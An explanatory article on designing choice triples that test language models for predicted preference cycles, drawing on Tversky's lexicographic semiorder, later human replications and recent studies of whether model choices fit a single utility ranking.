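# Planned choice triples that test AI models for predicted preference cycles

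## What is a predicted preference cycle, and why look for one in an AI model?

A preference cycle is a circular pattern of choices, such as taking x over y, y over z, and z over x. A cycle is predicted when a researcher works it out in advance from a hypothesis about how the chooser compares options, then looks for it with three options designed to produce it. Psychologists have tested people this way since the 1960s. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to learn whether one overall ranking accounts for its choices or whether several separate criteria fit them better. "Preference" here means only a pattern of choices and does not imply that a model wants or feels anything.

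### Transitivity and the single score

In a pairwise choice, a chooser answers one question by picking one of two options. Such choices are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), considered transitivity probably the most basic principle of choice. It is basic because anyone who chooses by score must follow it. Suppose every option has a number u, its utility, and the chooser always takes the option with the higher number. A cycle, in which the chooser prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, would require u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), so u(x) would have to be larger than itself. Conversely, if there are finitely many options and the chooser has an answer for every pair, transitive choices always allow such a score.

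Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, set a minimum requirement that an AI model's choices allow some ranking before anyone asks whether it ranks moral values well. They add that an orderly ranking proves little by itself, since a process with no moral content could also produce one. They also describe the "money pump" argument against cycles, in which someone could lead a cyclic chooser through trades that each look acceptable and leave it with its original option and less money.

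People do not always give the same answer to a repeated question, so Tversky worked with choice probabilities. P(x over y) is how often a chooser picks x over y, and the chooser prefers x if P(x over y) is above one half. Language models also vary in their answers, and the probability a model assigns to an answer can replace a count over repeated questions. For choice probabilities, transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity: if the chooser picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it picks x over z at least half the time. Suppose a chooser picks x over y in 70% of trials and y over z in 70%. If it picks x over z in 55% of trials, the condition holds, even though some sets of three answers will look circular. If it picks x over z in only 45%, the condition fails, and Tversky argued that inconsistency alone cannot explain such a failure.

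### How small differences add up to a cycle

Tversky's example is an employer who compares job applicants on intelligence and experience and regards intelligence as far more important. The strictest way to act on that is to choose the more intelligent applicant and consider experience only if their intelligence scores are exactly equal. This rule is called a lexicographic order. It works like the order of words in a dictionary and always gives a ranking.

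But intelligence scores are imprecise, so a sensible employer may ignore small differences. An ordering in which differences count only above some threshold is called a semiorder, which Duncan Luce described in 1956. A lexicographic semiorder combines the two ideas. It compares two options by the first attribute if the difference exceeds a threshold ε, and otherwise by the second. The table below shows Tversky's three applicants. The last two columns give them concrete values by setting ε to his suggested 3 IQ points, adding 110 points to each intelligence score, and measuring experience in months.

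| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience | IQ (ε = 3) | Months of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε | 116 | 18 |
| y | 3ε | 4ε | 119 | 12 |
| z | 4ε | 2ε | 122 | 6 |

The IQ gap between x and y is 3 points, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer goes by experience and takes x. The gap between y and z is also 3 points, so the employer again goes by experience and takes y. The gap between x and z is 6 points, which exceeds the threshold, so the employer goes by intelligence and takes z. The employer has then chosen x over y, y over z, and z over x.

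Each of these decisions is easy to defend, and Tversky thought the rule especially appealing where the main attribute is hard to measure. But two candidates who are each about as bright as a third may not be about as bright as each other. The employer ignores 3 points in the first comparison and 3 more in the second, and these add up to a difference the employer does care about.

The cycle also depends on the size of the IQ gaps. If the gaps are halved, the employer goes by experience every time and ranks x first, and if they are doubled, the employer goes by intelligence every time and ranks z first. Neither version produces a cycle, so a researcher can change the spacing to build control triples, which are closely matched sets on which the same rule predicts an ordinary ranking.

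The cycle appears when the criterion that settles the choice changes with the pair being compared. Having several attributes is not enough, because an employer who simply added the two columns would give x, y and z totals of 8ε, 7ε and 6ε and rank them in that order. Any fixed rate of exchange between intelligence and experience also produces a consistent ranking, because it turns two criteria into one score. The criteria also don't have to match the attributes on the page. Tversky noted that another employer might judge the same applicants on competence and sociability, so a prediction based on intelligence and experience could be wrong.

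### Why ask this of an AI model

One reason to look for a preference cycle comes from a theory about what training produces in a system. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and training strengthens the internal computations that came before a reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner used this idea to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values in their account as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, which they call shards. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

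David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) applies the account to reinforcement learners in general, including AI systems. When a reward arrives, a crude training signal strengthens all of the many computations that were just active, so the learner ends up with many stand-ins for the reward, each with its own triggers. Udell's human example is someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully staying away from the bar. Udell adds that if shards could bargain perfectly, the whole system would behave much like a maximiser of one blended utility function, so shard theory allows for cycles without requiring them. Udell expected that the theory would probably not work out.

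Some evidence of context-dependent goals comes from a small network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Predictions of its choice based on three distances in the maze were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The gain is moderate, the network is far simpler than a language model, and the experiment did not look for cycles.

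For more capable systems, there are arguments on both sides. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists a "kludge" of several motivations, some active only in certain contexts, as one outcome that reinforcement learning could favour. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motivation for each would be enough to get the highest reward. But a kludge does badly in unfamiliar situations, so varied training should strengthen more general motivations.

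Predicting a cycle from several drives requires a further assumption, that the options themselves are the context that determines which drive settles the choice. One drive would settle it when the options differ widely on some attribute, and another would when they don't, as in the employer example. Udell's overview does not make this assumption. If the prediction failed, the cause could be this assumption rather than shard theory. A successful prediction would be direct evidence about the model's choices, but only indirect evidence about the mechanism inside it.

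The opposing view is that one utility function describes a capable model well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models forced choices between outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They presented pairs in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. In such a model, the utility of each outcome varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ², and

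P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. The probability is above one half exactly when μₓ is greater than μᵧ. The means therefore place all 500 outcomes in a single order, and no choice of values for μ and σ can break weak stochastic transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues found that this description fitted better as models grew larger. They also drew sets of three outcomes at random, and for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models with scale.

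Later work has supported this in part. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, fitting a separate ranking for each model and topic. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models largely follow the axioms of utility theory, except that when options are nearly identical, they tend to pick one because of where it appears (position bias).

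Other results are harder to explain with a single score. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, collected numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels from six models and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models against a stricter condition than weak stochastic transitivity. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, they rejected the idea that the answers reflect one ranking plus noise. They prefer a mixture of orderings, in which a model draws one of several consistent rankings for each answer. Wasson and colleagues collected moral choices from five models, and a single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 choice sets.

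These studies differ in their questions and tests, so they contradict one another less than they may seem to. Mazeika and colleagues sampled their triples at random, Chawla and colleagues compared all pairs from lists of 50 items, and Wasson and colleagues paired descriptions of moral violations. None of the three groups specified beforehand which triples a model should cycle on.

### Why a count of cycles is not enough

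A chooser that flips a coin for every pair has no criteria, yet it cycles on a quarter of all triples on average. Each triple has three pairs with two possible answers each, which makes eight equally likely patterns. Six of these are rankings of x, y and z, and two are cycles, one in each direction.

A chooser with a consistent ranking will also sometimes produce a cycle by chance. Suppose it chooses x over y 80% of the time, y over z 80% of the time and x over z 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. One pass through the three pairs gives a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, which is 10%. These cycles are noise, and they become rare when the researcher repeats each question enough times and uses the majority answer.

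A low count can also mislead, because a chooser that follows the lexicographic semiorder without error may produce few cycles on random triples. A cycle needs neighbouring options within a threshold ε of each other on the first attribute, outer options more than ε apart, and a second attribute that runs in exactly the opposite order. If the two attributes vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that three random options form a cycle is ε²/2 − 2ε³/3 for thresholds up to one half. With a threshold of one tenth of the range, the chance is about 0.4%. Both a single utility function and this cyclic rule would therefore produce a cycle rate below 1% on random triples. Real outcomes don't reduce to two evenly spread attributes, but a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids is unlikely to contain many triples in which two attributes run in opposite orders in small steps.

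Tversky avoided the problem by asking whether he could produce cycles reliably, and under what conditions, rather than whether human preferences are transitive in general. He used the semiorder to design the options. He pointed out that random choice should spread violations evenly over the two directions, but in his experiment with gambles they all ran in the predicted direction, and nearly all occurred in the predicted places.

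For an AI model, too, the evidence depends on which triples produce cycles. The hypothesis predicts one of the eight possible patterns, so a model choosing at random would match it on one triple in eight, and on four separate triples in a row about once in 4,096 attempts. The hypothesis also predicts rankings without cycles on the control triples, where a model that chose erratically would still produce cycles.

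The researcher needs a good estimate of the threshold for this to work. Tversky observed that a gap between IQs of 123 and 127 may look significant to one person and negligible to another. One of his remedies was to treat each participant as a separate experiment and space the options to suit that person. The options must also be spaced to suit each language model, because if the steps in a triple are too wide or too narrow, the model will give an ordinary ranking even if it follows the rule exactly.

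## How did psychologists produce cycles on purpose, and did the result hold up?

Before 1969, several groups of researchers had looked for reliable violations of transitivity in people's preferences and found none. Tversky listed seven such studies and suggested that they had failed because the researchers had no theory of where to look, and because most of them asked about many options only a few times each. He asked about a few carefully spaced options many times, and some people produced cycles. Researchers have argued ever since about how many people do this and whether their preferences are really cyclic.

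### Tversky's five gambles

Each gamble in the first experiment offered one prize and otherwise nothing. The expected value in the last column is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

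Students saw each gamble on a card that gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made prizes easier to compare than chances, and nobody could calculate an exact expected value. Tversky expected some students to ignore a small difference in chance and take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the table, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who does both must break transitivity somewhere between A and E.

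To find such people, he gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short pretest with the four neighbouring pairs and the pair A and E, three times each. He kept the students who preferred the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred E to A. Eight qualified and came back once a week for five weeks. They answered all ten pairs four times per session, giving 20 answers per pair. Tversky mixed in pairs from five unrelated gambles so students would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, the student played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

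Six of the eight students produced at least one cycle in their majority choices. Tversky compared how well each student's answers fitted with and without the requirement of weak stochastic transitivity. He rejected the requirement at the 5% level for five of the eight students, and the lexicographic semiorder for only one. Interviewed afterwards, one student described the rule almost exactly. He said that neighbouring gambles differed little, so he took the higher payoff, but A and E differed a lot, so he took the better chance. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student didn't think so but wasn't sure.

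### Five critical triples and five controls

Neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24 in the chance of winning, or about 4 percentage points. Suppose a student ignores differences of up to 10 points. Gambles two steps apart differ by 8.3 points, so the student chooses the larger prize. Gambles three steps apart differ by 12.5 points, so the student chooses the better chance of winning. A triple then produces a cycle only if its middle gamble is at most two steps from each of the other two, and those two are at least three steps apart.

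Five gambles make ten triples, five of which meet this condition. The table lists all ten and shows how one of Tversky's eight students chose. For a triple such as ABD, the last column gives how often the student took A over B, B over D, and D over A. The majority choices form a cycle in the predicted direction when all three figures are above 50%.

| Triple | Gaps in steps | Prediction | One student's choices |
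|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | 1, 2, 3 | cycle | 75%, 65%, 55% |
| ACD | 2, 1, 3 | cycle | 70%, 80%, 55% |
| ACE | 2, 2, 4 | cycle | 70%, 60%, 85% |
| BCE | 1, 2, 3 | cycle | 85%, 60%, 60% |
| BDE | 2, 1, 3 | cycle | 65%, 85%, 60% |
| ABC | 1, 1, 2 | A, then B, then C | 75%, 85%, 30% |
| BCD | 1, 1, 2 | B, then C, then D | 85%, 80%, 35% |
| CDE | 1, 1, 2 | C, then D, then E | 80%, 85%, 40% |
| ABE | 1, 3, 4 | E, then A, then B | 75%, 40%, 85% |
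| ADE | 3, 1, 4 | D, then E, then A | 45%, 85%, 85% |

This student's choices fit the prediction on all ten triples, more neatly than the other students' choices did. The prediction is a cycle in five critical triples and no cycle in the other five, which serve as controls. In three of the controls, ABC, BCD and CDE, the gambles are so close together that the prize settles every choice. In the other two, ABE and ADE, one of the smaller gaps is already wide enough for the chance of winning to settle that choice. Each gamble appears in three critical triples and three control triples, so a special liking for one gamble would not explain the difference between the two groups. However, the ten triples are not independent tests, because they share ten pairs. A change in the majority choice between A and E, for example, would affect three triples.

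Five cycles is also the most possible with five options. Tversky gives the largest possible share of cyclic triples among k options as (k + 1) / (4(k − 2)). This share is one half for five options, but it falls towards one quarter as the list grows, which is the share expected from random choices. On a long list, therefore, we cannot distinguish the most cyclic chooser possible from a random one by counting cycles.

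A triple that is a control for one person can be critical for another, depending on their thresholds. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, worked out the other cases. If a person's threshold is between one and two steps, the cycles move to ABC, BCD and CDE. If it is between three and four steps, they move to ABE, ACE and ADE. A person whose threshold is below one step or above four will not cycle on any of the ten triples.

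### Changing the spacing and fitting it to the person

To test how much the spacing mattered, Tversky showed each of 36 new students three sets of gambles in one session. Set I was the original. Set II had the same prizes but doubled the steps in the chance of winning. Set III had the original chances but reduced the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10 cents, with a top prize of $3.70. Thirteen students met the criterion from his pretest on Set I, 6 on Set II and 8 on Set III.

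The drop on Set II makes sense if many students could ignore a difference of 4 percentage points but not one of 8. The drop on Set III is harder to explain with a lexicographic semiorder. Under that rule, students who ignore a difference in the chance of winning take the bigger prize even if it is only slightly bigger, so Sets I and III should give the same result. The results differ by only five students, but this suggests that some students also considered how much bigger the prize was.

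In the second experiment, Tversky estimated each person's threshold first and built the options around it. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between applicants to a college. Bar charts showed each applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. In a preliminary session, the students compared ten applicants in all 45 possible pairs. Neighbouring applicants differed by 3 points in intellectual ability, and the other two scores fell as intellectual ability rose. Tversky invited back the 15 students who mostly ignored small differences in intellectual ability but mostly chose the applicant with the higher score when the difference was large.

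He estimated a threshold for each of the 15 students by trying every value from 3 to 27 points. For each value, he counted the choices against intellectual ability where the gap was no larger than that value, plus the choices in favour of intellectual ability where the gap was at least that large. The value with the highest total became the estimate. He then sorted the students into four groups and gave each group five new applicants, with neighbours half a threshold apart. Gaps of one step were below the threshold, gaps of two steps were equal to it, and wider gaps were above it. The gambles had the same arrangement, with five critical triples out of ten.

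The choices closely followed the spacing between applicants. According to totals calculated from Tversky's figures, students chose the applicant with the lower intellectual score 78% of the time when the two were neighbours, half the time when they were two steps apart, and 13% of the time when they were further apart. The students' choices were cyclic in 30.7% of triples. The best-fitting choice probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity would have produced 19.9%, and the best-fitting semiorder would have produced 30.2%. Each student judged each pair only three times, so Tversky could not run his earlier test on individuals, but 14 of the 15 students had more cyclic triples than the best-fitting transitive probabilities predicted for them.

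The instructions may have helped produce the cycles. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most to them and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Those are the two reasons for using a lexicographic semiorder, so the experiment is better evidence that people can follow such a rule than that they would adopt it unprompted. None of them noticed their cycles. When one student saw the record, he or she said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule reasonable once Tversky explained it.

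### How many unselected people cycle?

Tversky could choose his participants because he was not measuring how common cycles are. That question became more pressing in 2006, when the psychologists Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic as a description of how most people choose between gambles. Under this rule, people first compare the worst outcomes and decide by those if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise they compare the chances and decide by those if they differ by at least 10 percentage points. If neither difference is large enough, they take the gamble with the bigger prize. In Tversky's gambles the worst outcome is always nothing, so the rule becomes a lexicographic semiorder with a threshold of 0.1. If the heuristic is right, most people should cycle on the five critical triples.

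Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested this prediction on unscreened college students. They gave 417 students the original prizes and 327 others prizes 100 times as large. Everyone saw the chances as numbers and answered each pair twice, with the gambles' positions swapped.

In both groups, the majority took the better chance of winning in all ten pairs. The priority heuristic predicts this for only the three widest pairs, so it was wrong about the other seven. Birnbaum and Gutierrez then looked at the triple ACE, which should cycle for any threshold between two and four steps. Of the 417 students, 220 gave the ranking E, C, A both times. Five repeated the predicted cycle, and another five repeated the opposite cycle, which the semiorder cannot explain. In the group with large prizes, one student repeated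 each cycle. Birnbaum and Gutierrez used disagreements between repeated answers to estimate error rates, and concluded that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second truly cycled on this triple.

These figures are far below earlier ones. By the criterion of Tversky's pretest, 36% of the students in his spacing study had appeared intransitive, and two replications by other researchers had found 33% and 36%. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected the display was the main reason, because their students had read exact percentages while Tversky's had seen discs. They ran a second experiment with pie charts and randomly gave half of the participants the percentages as well. They repeated this experiment with people recruited over the internet, most of whom were college graduates. The table below shows their results. The third column uses a criterion close to Tversky's, and the last gives the estimated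 share of people who truly cycle on ACE.

| Display | People | Looked intransitive | Truly cyclic on ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, original prizes | 417 students | 8% | 5% |
| Numbers, large prizes | 327 students | 9% | 1% |
| Pie charts with numbers | 161 students | 6% | 1.8% |
| Pie charts only | 160 students | 17% | 5.8% |
| Pie charts with numbers | 139 internet recruits | 19% | 1.1% |
| Pie charts only | 201 internet recruits | 27% | 5.8% |

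Cycles were more common when people could not read the chances as numbers, and in that condition Birnbaum and Gutierrez could reject the hypothesis that nobody cycled. Among the internet recruits, the share who looked intransitive came fairly close to Tversky's 36%. But most of these people probably met the criterion through inconsistent answers, as the much lower figures in the last column suggest. The estimates cover only one triple and would miss anyone whose threshold lay between one and two steps.

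Birnbaum and Gutierrez also suggested that the remaining cycles may occur because people cannot see the difference between two similar pie charts. If people treat the two chances as equal and otherwise weigh chance and prize in the ordinary way, they will cycle without following a semiorder.

They tested this with two extra choices. The first was between a risky gamble, with a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25, and a safer one, with a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25. The second offered the same amounts, but the chance of the higher amount was 95% in both gambles. Someone who compares one attribute at a time should ignore the chance, because it is the same in both gambles, and make the same choice in both cases. Someone who multiplies chances and prizes should switch from the safer gamble to the risky one. Of the 321 students, 190 made this switch both times they saw the two choices.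 So did 26 of the 37 who had looked intransitive on Tversky's gambles. This counts against the semiorder even for students who seemed to cycle, although a person could use one rule for Tversky's gambles and another for these.

Later experiments supported the same conclusion. In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, Birnbaum (2010) offered people a choice between a safe gamble that paid at least $49 and a risky one that could pay nothing. At first, 91% took the safe gamble. When Birnbaum raised only the risky gamble's prize or only its chance of winning, more than 80% still did. When he raised both, 65% took the risky gamble. Under any lexicographic semiorder, regardless of its thresholds or order of attributes, two changes cannot together reverse a choice if neither reverses it alone. Most people evidently combine attributes when they can read them as numbers, so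 the semiorder is a poor general account of how people choose between gambles.

### Are the majority cycles really cyclic preferences?

Another objection to the eight students' results is that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a consistent ranking at every moment, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober pointed out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose someone ranks three options x, y, z on a third of occasions, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. They would choose x over y two thirds of the time, y over z two thirds of the time, and z over x two thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though each one comes from an ordinary ranking. Chawla and colleagues prefer this kind of mixture of rankings as an explanation of language models' choices.

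If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the three choices in a cycle cannot add up to more than 2, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them. One of Tversky's students chose A over C in 70% of trials, C over E in 80%, and E over A in 75%. These add up to 2.25, which a mixture of rankings could produce only through chance variation in a small sample.

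Regenwetter and colleagues checked all eight students against this limit. Six exceeded it somewhere, but only the student just described did so by a clearly significant margin, and one other was borderline at the 5% level. The researchers also noted that Tversky's test was faulty because he judged significance with a standard distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had corrected this in 1985 and found that only one student significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

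Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using prizes adjusted for inflation and 20 answers per pair. Only one student significantly broke the limit, both on these gambles and on a second set of money gambles. No student did so on gambles for goods such as coffee or film rentals. The researchers regarded two significant results in 54 tests as no more than chance would produce. That is fair for the group as a whole, but this student may well have been a real exception, because both results were theirs and both were significant at the 1% level.

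They also objected that Tversky's method made students choose one gamble each time, even when the students had no preference. A person who is indifferent between several gambles will choose each gamble in a pair about half the time, and small random deviations from one half can form a majority cycle.

More recent analyses support Tversky's result more than earlier ones did. With improved methods, Ranyard and colleagues found that weak stochastic transitivity fits poorly for three of the eight students, a figure they say supersedes the one from 1985. They also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. These gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students and against a mixture of orderings for three. So a few of the 18 students Tversky originally tested probably did have cyclic preferences, though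 fewer than he reported.

Ranyard and colleagues also combined Tversky's data with four replications, for a total of 116 people. Three of the replications, with 77 people in all, had not screened their participants. In those three, the best-fitting model implies a violation of weak stochastic transitivity for 24 people (31%) and a violation that no mixture of orderings could produce for 11 (14%). These shares are well above Birnbaum and Gutierrez's estimates. The difference may come partly from the method of analysis and partly from the much larger number of answers per person in the replications.

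The comparison was mainly meant to find out which rule the cyclers follow. One candidate was a threshold rule similar to the lexicographic semiorder, in which the preference changes abruptly at a certain gap. The other was a simple additive difference model, in which the advantage in prize gradually gives way to the advantage in chance as the gap grows. Tversky had proved that rules of this type can cycle while using all the information. Of the 34 people in the five studies whose choices best fitted a model with cycles, the gradual rule fitted better for 23 and the threshold rule for 2, while neither was clearly better for the other 9.

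Both rules predict cycles on the same triples, so Tversky's method of building triples works under either. A cycle that appears as predicted therefore does not show that the chooser ignored small differences. Most of the people who cycled seem to have considered both attributes in every choice.

### Selection, display and individual thresholds

Tversky argued that how he picked his students with a pretest was irrelevant to whether any one of them violated transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues replied that one significant violation means less if it comes from the eight most promising people out of 18. Both points are correct, but they bear on different claims. A researcher can address both by using the pretest to predict who will violate transitivity and then testing everyone.

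Ranyard and colleagues did something close to this with four of the five studies, using either a pretest or a second set of answers from the same people. They predicted that 29 people would cycle, and a model with cycles fitted 19 of them best. Two of the studies had also followed up the 31 people not expected to cycle, and only 4 of them did. The method did worst on the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, where 2 of the 6 people predicted to cycle did so. Someone testing many language models can do the same by using one batch of answers to predict which models will cycle, then collecting new answers from all of them and also reporting the results for the models not expected to cycle.

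The display affects both how often cycles occur and what they mean. A language model usually receives chances and prizes as text, so the closest human comparison is the first experiment of Birnbaum and Gutierrez, in which the estimated share of true cyclers was 5% or less. They also mention an earlier study in which 4 of 11 people who read the gambles as text on a computer screen looked intransitive by Tversky's criterion, so text does not rule cycles out. Still, a researcher should not expect a model to cycle on these gambles just because Tversky's students did. If a model cycles only when the attributes are vague or hard to read, the cause may be poor discrimination between the options rather than a change of criterion.

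Thresholds varied even among the students who cycled. The curves that Ranyard and colleagues fitted to Tversky's six cyclers imply the gap at which each student switched from choosing by prize to choosing by chance of winning. Four switched at a gap of between two and three steps, one between one and two, and one between three and four. A fixed threshold of 0.1, as in the priority heuristic, would give the wrong set of critical triples for two of the six.

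A researcher who doesn't know the threshold is more likely to find a cycle with a chain of five options than with a single triple, because some part of the chain will cycle for any threshold between one and four steps. The researcher still has to decide which triples are critical before looking at the results, since almost any pattern of cycles would match some threshold. Tversky avoided this problem in his second experiment by estimating the threshold from one set of applicants and testing the prediction on another.

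## How are a critical triple and its matched controls built?

A researcher who doesn't know the chooser's threshold can use a chain of five gambles. With a good estimate of the threshold, three options are enough, and a short calculation gives their spacing. The calculation comes from published work on people, and researchers have used several of the checks below on people or language models. The worked triple, its controls and the version with draft replies are proposals. No published study appears to have run the whole design on a language model.

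### The spacing that produces a cycle

Take three evenly spaced options, x, y and z. Each step from x to y and from y to z raises the first attribute by δ and lowers the second. Neighbouring options therefore differ by δ on the first attribute, and x and z differ by 2δ. What a chooser with a lexicographic semiorder does depends on how these gaps compare with the threshold ε:

- If 2δ is no larger than ε, the chooser ignores every gap, goes by the second attribute each time and ranks the options x, y, z.
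- If δ is larger than ε, every gap counts, so the chooser goes by the first attribute each time and ranks them z, y, x.
- If δ is no larger than ε but 2δ exceeds it, the second attribute settles the two neighbouring pairs and the first attribute settles the outer pair. The chooser takes x over y, y over z, and z over x.

A cycle therefore requires ε/2 < δ ≤ ε. The chooser ranks the options by the second attribute if δ ≤ ε/2, and by the first if δ > ε.

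In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) gave the same kind of rule for a chain of five gambles, running from a 50% chance of $100 to a 66% chance of $84 in steps of 4 percentage points. A chooser whose threshold is above 4 points and no higher than 16 must cycle somewhere in the chain. Birnbaum and Bahra counted a difference equal to the threshold as large enough to decide the choice, whereas Tversky did not. The two versions differ on whether a cycle must occur only when the threshold is exactly 4 or 16 points, so a researcher can satisfy both by avoiding those values.

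Staying near the middle also helps because the estimate of ε will be somewhat wrong. A triple with step δ cycles for any threshold from δ up to, but not including, 2δ, so setting δ at two thirds of the estimate leaves equal room for error above and below it.

The steps in the second attribute must also be large enough to matter. Tversky's rule lets any difference in the second attribute decide, but Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, described a version with a threshold on every attribute. In Guo's example, a chooser facing Tversky's five gambles ignores prize differences of up to 35 cents. The prizes of neighbouring gambles differ by 25 cents, so this chooser has no preference between them. The only full cycle left is among A, C and E, where each step in the prize is 50 cents.

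### A worked triple and three controls

Suppose the threshold is 10 percentage points in the chance of winning. The band runs from just above 5 points to 10, and a step of 7 is near the middle. The critical triple is a 30% chance of $5.00 (x), a 37% chance of $4.50 (y) and a 44% chance of $4.00 (z). The three controls change only the chances.

| Triple | Chances for x, y, z | Gaps x–y, y–z, x–z | Threshold rule | Linear trade-off |
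|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30%, 37%, 44% | 7, 7, 14 | cycle | z, y, x |
| Compressed | 30%, 34%, 38% | 4, 4, 8 | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| Stretched | 30%, 42%, 54% | 12, 12, 24 | z, y, x | z, y, x |
| Moved middle | 30%, 31%, 44% | 1, 13, 14 | z, x, y | z, x, y |

The last column describes a chooser who adds up the two attributes, which the next subsection explains. The threshold rule's predictions follow from the gaps in chance. In the critical triple, x beats y and y beats z because a 7-point gap is too small to count, so the bigger prize wins. But z beats x because a 14-point gap counts, so the better chance wins. In the compressed control, the widest gap is only 8 points, so the bigger prize always wins. In the stretched control, the narrowest gap is 12 points, so the better chance always wins.

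In the third control, x and z are unchanged and y drops from 37% to 31%. The gap between x and y is now 1 point, so x still wins on its prize. The gap between y and z has grown to 13 points, so z now wins on its chance. Since z still beats x, the order is z, x, y.

This control is the closest match to the critical triple because only one number differs. The prizes, the range of chances, and gambles x and z are the same, so the question about x and z is the same word for word. The predicted answer changes only for y and z. If a model gave circular answers to the critical triple because of something odd about these prizes or the gamble with a 44% chance, the model would probably do so here too. The other two controls each change two gambles and how far apart the outer options are.

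A researcher can also move y through the whole range between x and z. With a threshold of 10 points, the predicted order is z, x, y when y's chance is below 34%, a cycle is predicted from 34% to 40%, and the predicted order is y, z, x above 40%. This gives a control on each side of the cycle and tests where the cycle begins and ends. Those boundaries are harder to match by luck than a single cycle.

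All four predictions in the table hold for any threshold from 8 points up to, but not including, 12. Outside that range, the compressed or the stretched control can become critical. For example, a model with a threshold of 7 points would cycle on both the critical triple and the compressed control. The predicted order for the moved-middle control holds over a wider range of thresholds, from 1 point up to 13.

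Another weakness of the compressed control is that its three gambles have nearly equal expected values ($1.50, $1.53 and $1.52). A model that chooses by expected value would be almost indifferent among them, so its answers could form a cycle by chance. The expected values in the moved-middle control are $1.50, $1.40 and $1.76, which are much easier to tell apart.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, avoided triples with equal or nearly equal expected values for this reason. They built their lotteries from a different theory of cycles, based on a mathematical puzzle about lotteries that beat one another in a circle. In one of their triples, X pays £15 with a probability of two thirds and otherwise £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27 with a probability of one third and otherwise £5. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds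 of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Someone who always chooses the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

On this triple, 59% of participants cycled the first time and 60% the second, and 26% gave the same cycle both times. But the most common cycle ran in the opposite direction to the puzzle's. Butler and Pogrebna had expected that two tendencies might work in opposite directions, and they used the puzzle to find promising lotteries rather than to predict choices. Their result is good evidence that careful design can produce many cycles, but weaker evidence about what causes them, because they did not predict a direction. The band rule does predict one, so a cycle in the opposite direction would count against it.

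### Why a linear trade-off never cycles

The main alternative to the threshold rule is to consider both attributes in every choice and trade one for the other at a fixed rate. Suppose each percentage point of chance is worth 10 cents to someone who chooses this way. A gamble's score is then its prize in cents plus ten times its chance in percentage points. In the critical triple, x scores 500 + 300 = 800, y scores 820 and z scores 840, so this chooser prefers z to y and y to x.

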